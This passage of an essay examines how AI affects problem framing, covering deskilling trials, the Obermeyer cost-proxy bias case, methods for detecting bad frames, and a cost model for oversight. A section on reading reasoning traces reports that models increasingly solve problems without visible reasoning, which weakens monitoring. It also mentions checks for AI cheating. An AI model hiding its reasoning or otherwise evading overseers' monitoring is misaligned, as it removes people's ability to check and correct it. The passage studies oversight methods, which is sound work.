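If people stop framing problems, they may become worse at judging the frames an AI system proposes. Researchers have measured skill loss in other kinds of work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems and then took it away without warning for the last three. These participants solved 71% of the last three, while people who had never had it solved 77%. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

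The groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so some of the gap between those who wanted answers and those who wanted hints may reflect motivation. An earlier version of the experiment found a larger difference, 57% compared with 74%. It had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second version, and the effect shrank but remained.

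Other trials show that AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how people use it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores in mathematics practice by 48%, but they later did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A tutoring version that guided students largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts.

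A study of colonoscopies is closer to a supervisor's work, which also depends on noticing things. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the clinics' workloads may also have changed.

People may not notice that they are getting worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they later did alone. A manager whose AI-assisted projects go well could overestimate her own ability to spot a bad frame.

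It is uncertain how far this applies to framing. A manager who rarely gets clear feedback on her frames may not have much framing skill to lose. She is more likely to lose her familiarity with the wards if an agent reads the records and talks to the staff for her. To find out, researchers would have to study people who delegate framing to AI for months, then test them on new problems without it.

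### Right answers that nobody understands

People may learn nothing from an answer they asked for, even if it is correct. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) considers what would happen if this became normal in mathematical research. Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of that research, and then asks what mathematicians want from it. He starts with the goal of solving unsolved problems and restates it four times. Each time, he finds a result that would satisfy the goal as stated but disappoint mathematicians.

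| Goal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Solve as many unsolved problems as possible | The proofs may be wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody may understand a correct proof |
| Also communicate them so that mathematicians understand them | Other mathematicians may never use the result |
| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | The result may never become part of the standard theory |
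| Also incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao marks this version "final attempt?" |

The words "as many as possible" no longer appear from the fourth version onwards. By then the goal depends on other mathematicians' time, which authors and their tools can't increase at will.

Some of the failures have already happened. Mathematicians received false proofs of famous conjectures long before AI. Bloom's website of Erdős problems now has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has agreed to check and vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do this themselves.

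Better writing may not be enough. Tao argues that AI can polish a proof so thoroughly that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

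These goals used to advance together because a person who solved a hard problem often had to develop a new technique, which others then learned, taught and applied elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of overall progress. Tao expects this to change because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. He thinks AI is especially good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure, and that AI companies gain most from results they can count and advertise.

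Suppose mathematicians solve 100 problems a year and understand all 100 proofs. AI then raises the number solved to 10,000, but people have time to understand only 150 of the proofs. They still understand more than before, and the only loss so far is that the number of problems solved no longer indicates how much people understand. But if universities keep hiring people based on how many problems they solve, mathematicians will have a reason to spend less time on understanding, and the number of proofs they understand may fall.

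Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This rule would delay a verified proof that nobody can explain, even though an engineer who only needs to know that a method works could safely use it. Understanding matters more to people who want to build on a result or supervise its use. If the hospital manager doesn't know why earlier discharges free beds for emergency patients, she won't foresee the problem when local care homes stop accepting people before noon.

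### Frames that people would miss

AI can also widen a person's view of a problem. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation using 15 documents. Under a professional framework for such work, negotiators identify where the parties agree, what interests lie behind their stated positions and what the negotiators' own organisation can't concede. These points cover much of a problem frame, including what is wanted and what is fixed.

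People who prepared with AI covered more of what negotiators thought good preparation should include than people who prepared without it. Those whose software was organised around the framework covered more than those with an ordinary chatbot. But the framework didn't help them cover the risks of a proposed deal, and few people asked the AI to check or challenge the analysis. Participants kept their notes and AI transcripts while answering the final questions, so the scores don't measure how much they had understood.

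The improvement was in areas the framework already covered. A more ambitious hope is that AI will propose a frame nobody has thought of. Sabbah and Li (2025) explore this in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, a conceptual paper from City, University of London with two worked examples and no experiment. They propose a method in which people and a language model take turns discovering a problem, defining it and testing the definition on simulated users.

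In one example, a fictitious company is losing users of its productivity app. OpenAI's o3-mini first attributes the loss to a cluttered screen. When asked to reframe the problem, it points to the mental effort of navigating the app. It then simulates 30 users, whose reactions favour a third frame, that the app works badly with other tools. Because o3-mini also wrote the customer feedback, the example illustrates the method but can't establish that it finds the right problem.

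The other example is a real case of violence in Kings Cross, Sydney. Kees Dorst, one of the researchers behind the train study, had described how the authorities dealt with it by treating the area like a music festival. Sabbah and Li gave o3-mini the problem and kept asking for new perspectives. It offered "complex urban dynamics", then "socio-environmental interactions", a frame about media coverage and a "dynamic urban laboratory". It began to treat the area as an event to manage only after they suggested a music festival.

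Sabbah and Li conclude that human input was pivotal. But they already knew the festival frame from Dorst's work, so the example doesn't show that another person would have thought of it. The example is also a single conversation with a small model that is now old.

In the most direct experiment, Shin and colleagues found no benefit from using AI. They asked 280 people with design experience to reframe everyday problems, such as an office whose growing staff can't agree on where to have lunch together. Some worked alone, while others used GPT-4o to generate complete frames, follow a nine-step method or talk the problem through. Fifteen experts rated the frames without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings of novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between methods.

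The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one. Among people who used AI, those who scored well on a quiz about reframing produced more novel frames than those who scored badly. People who worked alone showed no clear gap, but only 18 of them had scored well, so the experiment could have missed a real one. If AI mainly helps people who already know how to reframe, people who lose that skill would also lose much of the benefit.

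There is better evidence that AI can counter a mental set. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, one person suggested using car cameras for video calls. The model mentioned that the cameras could also work in infrared and low light, and the person developed the idea into a security system. The researchers examined the conversations of 20 people in the question group and found that eight had added a new idea of this kind. The model gave these eight a fact or an analogy from outside their line of thought, much like the hints that helped Wiley's baseball fans.

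An AI system could also tell someone that a brief is poor. Recent agents are much better at asking for missing facts, but asking how many seconds count as "quick" is easier than asking whether speed is the right goal. Sabbah and Li had to request each new perspective, but someone who is satisfied with a brief has no reason to request another perspective.

### One frame, several frames or your own first

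Asking AI for a single frame is quickest and probably carries the greatest risk of anchoring. The closest evidence comes from the group whose ideas GPT-4.1 rewrote. This group had the largest gain in quality, and almost all the participants whose conversations the researchers examined accepted the rewrites.

Asking for several frames doesn't guarantee real alternatives. Shin and colleagues let one group generate as many complete frames as they liked. Most generated more than one set, but their final choices were no better than those of people working alone. Maier and colleagues' suggestion group also saw several alternatives, and their ideas became slightly less varied. The question group's alternatives drew on analogies from other fields, and participants then had to develop one alternative by answering questions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the analogies from the effect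 of the extra work.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. The manager might therefore do better to ask how an airport or a bakery would see her problem than to ask for five more frames. But nobody has shown that more varied frames lead to better outcomes.

*Timing Matters* suggests that people's ideas stay more independent when they frame the problem before using AI. But this isn't enough by itself. Everyone whose ideas GPT-4.1 rewrote had first written an idea of their own, in ten words or fewer, and their ideas still became more alike. Shin and colleagues didn't test framing first, because their designers either worked alone throughout or had AI available from the start.

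No experiment seems to have compared all three approaches on problem frames and then tracked the results when people acted on those frames. In the meantime, the manager can spend a few minutes writing down her own frame before she consults the system. If the system's frame differs from hers, she can at least see which assumptions it added.

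## How an evaluator can detect a bad frame

A manager who compares her own frame with an AI system's can see where they differ, but not whether either is wrong. To find that out, she needs to check both frames for faults she can confirm. Five such faults cover most of the cases so far.

| Fault | Example from the emergency department | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong goal, or a proxy that comes apart from the goal | Minutes until the first clinician, when the hospital wants people out of its corridors | The first wait falls and the corridor stays full |
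| A missing constraint | A rota that ignores the legal limit on doctors' hours | Some shifts break the limit |
| An invented constraint | Treating the time of ward rounds as fixed | Nobody can say what fixes it |
| An omitted party or fact | Leaving out the care homes that take patients after discharge | Discharges stall when the homes are full |
| A false premise | Assuming that most delays begin at triage | Records show that they begin on the wards |

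A proxy is something people measure because they can't easily measure what they want. The cockpit door rules had the fourth fault because they left out the danger from a pilot already inside.

An agent that chooses between the hospital's two waits without telling anyone has omitted a party, which is one of the faults on the list. The list doesn't include frames that someone merely dislikes.

### Errors of the third kind

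Statistics students learn to distinguish false alarms, such as concluding that a useless drug works, from misses, such as concluding that a useful drug doesn't. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third kind of error, which he defined as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

In one of his examples, an engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, the smallest his method could detect. He wanted to estimate the average size and the spread. The statistician was busy, so he gave the engineer a paper on samples that lack their lower end. But the list wasn't a sample. The engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage were larger than each size on the list, so his data were the percentages, not the sizes. They discovered the mistake when one of the engineer's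 calculations gave a number far outside the range of a table in the paper.

In another example, a geneticist comparing two kinds of radiation said he had "corrected" his neutron doses for a 7% contamination by gamma rays. He had reduced the doses, but his mutation counts still included the mutations that the gamma rays had caused. The statistician could have found this out by asking what the correction was.

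Kimball blamed poor communication and thought that patient, persistent questioning would prevent most such errors. His evidence was a few cases, mostly from his own experience, and he admitted that nobody could know how many other cases had gone unnoticed.

*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) redefined the error as a probability, the chance that someone's solution answers a different problem from the one that needed solving. Kimball's version is a mistake that someone discovers in a particular case, whereas this one is a rate, so an evaluator estimating it also has to count the errors that nobody noticed.

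Other statisticians have explained why the error is easy to make. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, David Hand argues that statisticians should first work out what the researcher needs to ask, but that many instead answer a question their mathematics can handle. The magazine *Significance* repeats a remark attributed to George Box, which distinguishes the big approximation of replacing the real problem with a formal one from the small approximation of solving the formal problem inexactly. Ordinary accuracy checks measure only the small one.

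### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

A health-care algorithm in the United States had a large error in its framing and hardly any error within that frame. Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm of this type at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

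The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who decided whether they would benefit. The health systems wanted to find the people with the greatest need for care, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

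The program predicted costs well. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the program by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong with it and little sign of bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues then measured illness using diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings from the patients' health records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

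Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients received less care or different care. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore made them look healthier than they were.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill people turned out to be, which can't be known in advance, so the increase would probably be smaller in practice.

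They also trained three new programs on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each program's scores.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
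| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The original frame was not the best one even for saving money, which was part of the health systems' purpose. These programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a more sensible target than total cost even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, and it too would have selected many more Black patients.

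The maker of the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the maker and the researchers changed only the program's target, to one that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Measuring the goal without the proxy

The check that exposed this fault is fairly simple to copy. The evaluator first describes the goal without mentioning the proxy, for example as "find the people who most need care". She then finds a measure of that goal from a different source and checks whether cases with the same proxy score also score the same on the new measure. If they don't, she looks for the groups that lose out.

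The hospital manager could do this with last year's records, before anyone changes a rota. She would pick out the days when patients waited about 30 minutes for a clinician and check how long they stayed in total. If people who went home left quickly and people who needed a bed spent the night on a trolley, the wait for a clinician would be a poor guide to crowding.

The second measure needs to be free of the first one's flaw, but it usually shares some of it. Doctors can't diagnose a condition in someone who never visits them, so a count of diagnoses also depends on access to care. In the health-care study, this dependence probably made the gap between Black and white patients look smaller than it was. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings strengthen the finding, although they too exist only for people who had the tests.

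Most outsiders can't make such a comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs, its target and the patients' later health, which companies seldom release together.

### Comparing frames that people made separately

A second frame may still help an evaluator who has no second measure. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* observes that specialists see the same situation differently, so one consultant might blame an organisation's structure while an industrial engineer blames the flow of materials. The article treats these differences as a source of error and argues that consultants need a method for reducing that error.

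An evaluator can also learn from disagreements about the frame. She gives each person or system the original request and the same records, but not the first frame, since people tend to anchor on what they have seen. Each answers the four questions that make up a frame, and she compares the answers line by line. Suppose a ward nurse lists the pharmacy's opening hours among the things the hospital could change, and the agent lists them as fixed. The evaluator could settle that by calling the pharmacy. If the nurse lists shorter stays as the goal and the agent lists a shorter first wait, the hospital should choose between them.

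Each of the three health programs had a target that was a reasonable reading of "patients who need help", and the programs performed fairly similarly by the usual measures of prediction. Comparing their lists would have shown the hospital that the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients on the list, even if the hospital hadn't yet decided which target was right.

Agreement between frames is much weaker evidence, because it can come from shared information. All nine train designers decided to keep newspapers separate, but they had all worked from the same information sheets.

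### Attacking the assumptions

Ian Mitroff, who had redefined the Type III error, and Richard Mason developed a method for finding and debating the assumptions behind a plan, which they described in a 1981 book on strategic planning. The method begins by dividing people into groups likely to see the problem differently. Each group lists everyone who could affect the plan or be affected by it, and asks what it would have to assume about each of them for the plan to succeed. The group then rates each assumption on how much the plan depends on it and how certain it is. The groups debate the assumptions that are both important and uncertain, and try to agree on a new set.

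For the hospital's new rota, one group might write down the assumption that a doctor at the front door can start treatment even when no bed is free. Another might write that patients who are ready to leave have somewhere to go. Both assumptions are important, and someone could check either against a week of records. The list of affected people can also help the groups notice anyone it leaves out.

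In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that debated opposing plans, groups with a devil's advocate and groups that sought consensus. Raters judged the assumptions and recommendations of the first two to be better than those of the consensus groups. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions, which may be one reason organisations don't use the other two methods more often.

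A premortem is quicker. Klein, who studied the fire commanders, recommends asking a team to imagine that its plan has failed completely and having each member write down why. The certainty in this wording seems to matter. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people wrote longer explanations for an event when they took it as certain, whether it was in the past or the future.

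However, a longer explanation may still miss the right reason. The hospital's team might imagine that the rota failed because doctors refused to work it, and never consider that it could succeed and still leave the corridor full. The evaluator can guard against this by asking the team to suppose that the plan met its target but everyone was disappointed, and to explain what happened.

### Scoring the parts of a frame

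A frame can have a serious fault and still lead to the best possible answer in the case at hand, as research on optimisation shows. An optimisation model describes a problem mathematically in three parts: an objective to maximise or minimise, variables that the solver may change, and constraints that a solution must satisfy. These correspond closely to what is wanted, what may be changed and what is fixed.

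Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, had language models turn verbal descriptions into such models, then scored the parts separately. In one test, the problem was to assign aircraft to routes at the lowest cost. The reference model had four constraints. The language model found two of them, on the supply of aircraft and the demand for seats. It missed a capacity limit and the rule that each assignment is a yes-or-no choice, and it added a rule that no number could be negative. Its recall was 50%, because it found two of the four reference constraints, and its precision was 67%, because two of the three constraints it wrote were in the reference. Ask-F1 combines the same two fractions for questions.

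The solution was still exactly as good as the reference solution, because a missing constraint makes no difference if the best answer respects it anyway. If an agent forgets that a hospital has only 12 doctors per shift, nobody will notice while the best rota needs 10, but the mistake will show in the first winter week when the agent schedules 14.

The aircraft result recurred in a harder problem about scheduling landings. GPT-5 reached the best solution with all six prompts that Refai and Ahmed tried, even though it had recovered only three-quarters of the constraints with four of them.

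Refai and Ahmed conclude that finding all the constraints matters most for getting good solutions, partly because faulty constraints correlated with poor solutions (0.92). Much of that correlation probably comes from one attempt by a small Llama model, whose solution was off by 160 times the correct value. No other reported error exceeded the correct value. Their examples better support the narrower claim that checking only the solution can miss a fault in the frame.

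Calculating recall requires a reference version, which the hospital doesn't have. But an evaluator can still check a frame part by part. She can ask where each constraint came from, which tends to expose invented constraints. She can also look in the frame for each rule she knows the hospital must follow, which tends to expose missing ones.

### Asking again in different words

An evaluator can test a system's frame for consistency without knowing the right answer by wording the request in several ways that mean the same thing and comparing the results. The rewordings need an audit, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, because a careless rewording may change the task.

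*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine, and ran a smaller experiment with simulated robots. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a chain whose local branch has closed and asks which company to name. Specialists classed this as a question about courts. The facts of the case were the same in every version of the test, but some versions asked whether it was a courts question, others asked whether it was a consumer question, and some included a premise such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop.

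The models answered 55% to 62% of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the question named the right answer, and fell for most models when it named a wrong one. The best model answered every multiple-choice version correctly in 35.2% of cases. On the yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was between 52% and 61%, and no model answered every version correctly for any case.

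That last result sounds worse than it is. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions, so a model with an independent 60% chance of getting each one right would almost never get them all right. The models also did barely better than chance on these questions, some of which were awkward to read ("This is not a courts question, correct?"). The multiple-choice results are more informative, though the models had at most 70 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first.

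*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a bigger effect in 82 models from 11 families. The models chose between A and B in an imaginary vote. Anyone who chose A would live, but those who chose B would live only if enough other people chose B too. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording began by emphasizing that A was safe, and in 68.8% when it emphasized that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

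The wordings aren't perfectly equivalent. The second doesn't state that people who choose A always survive, and it leaves out what happens in a tie. A careful reader can infer the first point, but having to infer it may cause part of the shift. This seems unlikely to explain the whole shift, because the Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it.

An evaluator would want to know when an agent frames two requests with the same meaning in incompatible ways, because at least one frame doesn't follow from the request. Either the agent made a mistake, or the request left something open and the agent filled the gap differently depending on the wording.

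Consistency doesn't show that a frame is sound, because an agent can make the same mistake every time. An agent that always took "waiting" to mean the first wait would answer consistently however the problem was reworded. In the voting study, DeepSeek's models shifted least, choosing B in 25% of trials and then in 35%, but that doesn't show they understood the vote better. A model that always chose A would be just as consistent as one that always chose B.

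### Reading the reasoning trace

An agent's reasoning trace may show where the agent chose its frame. The evaluator looks for the step where the agent turned the request into something measurable, and for words such as "assume" or "fixed", then compares what she finds with the request. If the agent wrote "minimise time to first clinician" and the request was only about "waiting", the agent made a choice that she can question.

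*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading traces as promising but imperfect, and warns that the opportunity may not last. It focuses mainly on catching systems that intend to misbehave. A system that misunderstands a request has nothing to hide, which makes the evaluator's job easier in one way, but it also has no reason to write down an assumption it never thought to question. Li and colleagues found that failed traces read almost as coherently as successful ones. Nobody seems to have measured how many framing errors people catch by reading traces.

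It is also becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, models now solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes.

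A model could decide which wait a hospital means without writing anything, since this is surely a much shorter step than a 40-minute mathematics problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual practice of having one AI system review another's actions as well as its reasoning. An evaluator can also look for the frame in an agent's actions. She might give the agent an invented week in which one rota shortens the first wait and another shortens the total stay, and see which it recommends. Its choice would show what it was pursuing even if its trace was blank, but a single test covers only the conflict she thought of.

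### Planting faults and counting the catches

Evaluators can measure how well any of these checks works by planting faults. They take frames that they have good reason to think are sound, remove a constraint from one, insert a false premise into another, and mix these with untouched frames. Reviewers then apply the check without knowing which frames were altered. The evaluators count how many planted faults the reviewers notice and how many sound frames they reject.

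Elfeki and colleagues did something similar when they removed information from tasks to see whether agents would ask for it. AISI has tested an automated checker for cheating in a similar way, using examples of cheating that people had already identified to see how many the checker missed. It treated the checker's later counts as a lower bound on the true number of cases.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the faults that remain. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 faults and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. They also find seven real faults that nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, the total number of real faults is about

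7 ÷ 0.7 = 10

and three are still there. This is the sort of count that Mitroff and Featheringham's definition needs and Kimball's anecdotes couldn't supply.

The estimate is imprecise because, with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real faults between eight and 15. A more serious weakness is the assumption that reviewers catch real faults as often as planted ones. People can plant only faults they have thought of, and the dangerous ones are often those that nobody has thought of. A team that believed cost was a fair measure of need, for example, wouldn't have planted that mistake in a test. The share of planted faults that reviewers catch is therefore likely to overstate the share of real faults they catch.

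### What a warning is worth

Even a fairly good check raises many false alarms when most frames are sound. Suppose an organisation reviews 100 frames, of which 10 are bad, and its check catches 70% of the bad frames but wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. The check would flag 7 bad frames and 18 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad frames | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Good frames | 18 | 72 | 90 |
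| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 25 flagged frames, seven are bad, so a warning is right only 28% of the time. A reviewer who treats every warning as proof will reject 18 good frames, and one who starts ignoring warnings after too many false alarms will accept bad frames. The check still helps, because a flagged frame is almost three times as likely to be bad as an average one, and only 4% of the frames that pass are bad. If only two of the 100 frames were bad, a warning would be right about 7% of the time.

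So it makes sense to treat a warning as a reason to look again, ideally in another way. Suppose a second check is equally good and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Applied to the 25 flagged frames, it would flag 4.9 of the seven bad ones and 3.6 of the 18 good ones, on average. A frame with two warnings would then be bad with a probability of

4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 3.6) ≈ 58%

An evaluator who requires both warnings will miss about half of the bad frames, which never get both. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a bad frame does and how much the reviews cost.

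The improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors, which is hard to achieve. If the second check makes the same errors as the first, it will flag the same 25 frames, and its warnings will add no information. Asking the same model again has much the same problem. In Kim and colleagues' study, every model answered all the multiple-choice versions of a case correctly hundreds of thousands of times more often than if its errors had been independent. Each model's errors were concentrated in particular cases, so a model that was wrong about a case once was likely to be wrong about it again.

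Consulting several models may not reveal a bad frame, because the same wording can influence them all in the same way. In the voting study, all 11 model families moved towards B under the second wording. Six of them, including Claude, Gemini and Llama, never chose B under the first wording. An evaluator who consulted those six using the first wording would have seen complete agreement and might have taken it for confirmation.

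People can share a frame too. The doctors who received the health algorithm's scores knew their patients and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If they had chosen the sickest patients at each score, it would have been 26.9%. The Society of Actuaries had also reviewed the ten most widely used programs of this kind, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

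## Whether checking the frame prevents more harm than checking the work

A reviewer might catch most bad frames and still be wasting her time, if somebody else would have noticed them a week later or if the same hours would have prevented a disaster elsewhere. To say that oversight matters most at the frame is to compare it with oversight of the plan, the execution and the result. One common measure for all four is the harm that an hour of human attention prevents:

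*harm prevented per hour = p × d × (1 − r) × L ÷ h*

Here *p* is the chance of an error at that point, *d* is the chance that a person who checks there will catch it, *r* is the chance that someone would catch it later anyway, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *h* is the number of hours the check takes.

### The hospital in numbers

Suppose the hospital plans to run the agent's new rota for six months. All figures below are invented. Losses are in pounds and include harm to patients, although putting a price on a patient spending a night on a trolley is itself a value judgement.

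| | *p* | *d* | *r* | *L* | *h* | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | £200,000 | 4 | £6,000 |
| Plan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | £40,000 | 3 | £1,200 |
| Execution | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.25 | £300,000 | 20 | £225 |
| Result | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | £50,000 | 10 | £700 |

For the frame, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × £200,000 ÷ 4 = £6,000. An hour checking the frame prevents five times as much harm as an hour checking the plan, because a wrong goal is expensive and there is only a one in five chance that anyone will notice it later.

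Now suppose the department's weekly report shows the total stay next to the first wait, and the ward nurses read it. If the hospital has chosen the wrong wait, there is a 90% chance that someone will notice. Nothing else changes, but the figure for the frame falls to

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × £200,000 ÷ 4 = £750

and the plan now comes first. The order reverses once *r* for the frame rises above 0.84. The frame is as likely to be wrong as before, and the manager is as likely to spot the mistake, but her check adds less because the nurses would probably have spotted it too.

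Changing other quantities can also reverse the order. With the numbers in the table, watching the agent at work would rank above checking the frame if a wrong action could cost more than £8 million, as the loss of every patient record might. It would also rank first if it took less time. Approving only the few irreversible actions might take half an hour instead of 20 hours, and would prevent £9,000 of harm per hour if it caught as many errors.

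These figures are averages over a whole check, and the next hour may prevent much less harm. After four hours on the frame, the manager has caught half of the possible errors, so the chance that one remains is 0.15. If another four hours worked equally well, they would prevent £3,000 of harm per hour. But she will probably overlook the same things again, like the chess players who kept looking at the smothered mate. If a second reading catches only a tenth of the remaining errors, it prevents £600 of harm per hour, and she should turn to the plan. So it may be best to check the frame first, even if most of the hours should go to the plan.

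The formula also treats an error that someone catches later as costing nothing, although the hospital would have to redo some of the work. If late correction costs *C*, then (1 − *r*) × *L* becomes

(1 − *r*) × *L* + *r* × *C*

The cost of late correction can determine which check prevents more harm. Suppose the nurses are reading the weekly report, so *r* for the frame is 0.9. If starting again from a new goal costs £30,000 and repairing a faulty plan costs £5,000, checking the frame again prevents more harm, about £1,760 per hour compared with £1,350 for checking the plan. If an agent can redo either job overnight for £1,000, the figures are about £780 for the frame and £1,230 for the plan.

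### What it costs to correct an error late

Software engineers have long believed that errors take far more effort to fix when they are found late. Barry Boehm made the case in the 1970s and in a 1981 book, using data on large systems from companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. In one widely copied chart, an error in the requirements takes about 40 times as much effort to fix at acceptance testing as at the start. Another shows the effort rising a hundredfold for larger projects even before delivery. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and the manual.

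Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the evidence for this belief and found little. Almost every citation led back to Boehm, and they could identify only nine sources based on real projects. One later paper had listed nine "studies" in support, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded where each error arose and where someone removed it. To estimate the time each error took, Menzies and colleagues divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of errors found. The table shows the figures for errors in the requirements.

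| Where the team removed the error | Median time | Time exceeded by the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design review | 10 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

Menzies and colleagues' statistical test found no significant difference between these stages. The times varied so much that the test might have missed a twofold or threefold rise, but it should have detected one close to Boehm's fortyfold rise. They suggest that the effect may have existed only when punch cards and slow tools made every change laborious.

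The 171 teams' projects were mostly small, with a median of six people and about two months' work, and Boehm had reported a flatter curve for small projects. All the teams used a method developed at the institute where two of the authors worked, and it put unusual effort into early reviews. The data also end at delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had told an earlier workshop that errors in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, though nobody has published the figures behind that claim.

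The logs are also limited as evidence about framing because they contain only errors that somebody found. A team that built the wrong product without making errors in the work would have had nothing to log. Repair time is also only part of the loss. The time it takes to change the lock on a cockpit door does not account for the deaths of 150 people.

The results weaken the argument that an early mistake must be hard to correct because so much work depends on it. But the hospital can't undo the six months in which patients spent nights on trolleys. The loss depends mostly on whether people act on a wrong frame before anyone discovers it, and on how much of what they do is permanent.

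### Correct answers to the wrong question

Evidence on how often later checks catch a framing error is harder to find, because people rarely record the intended question. Mathematics is a partial exception. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave an AI system called Aletheia the 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to the answers.

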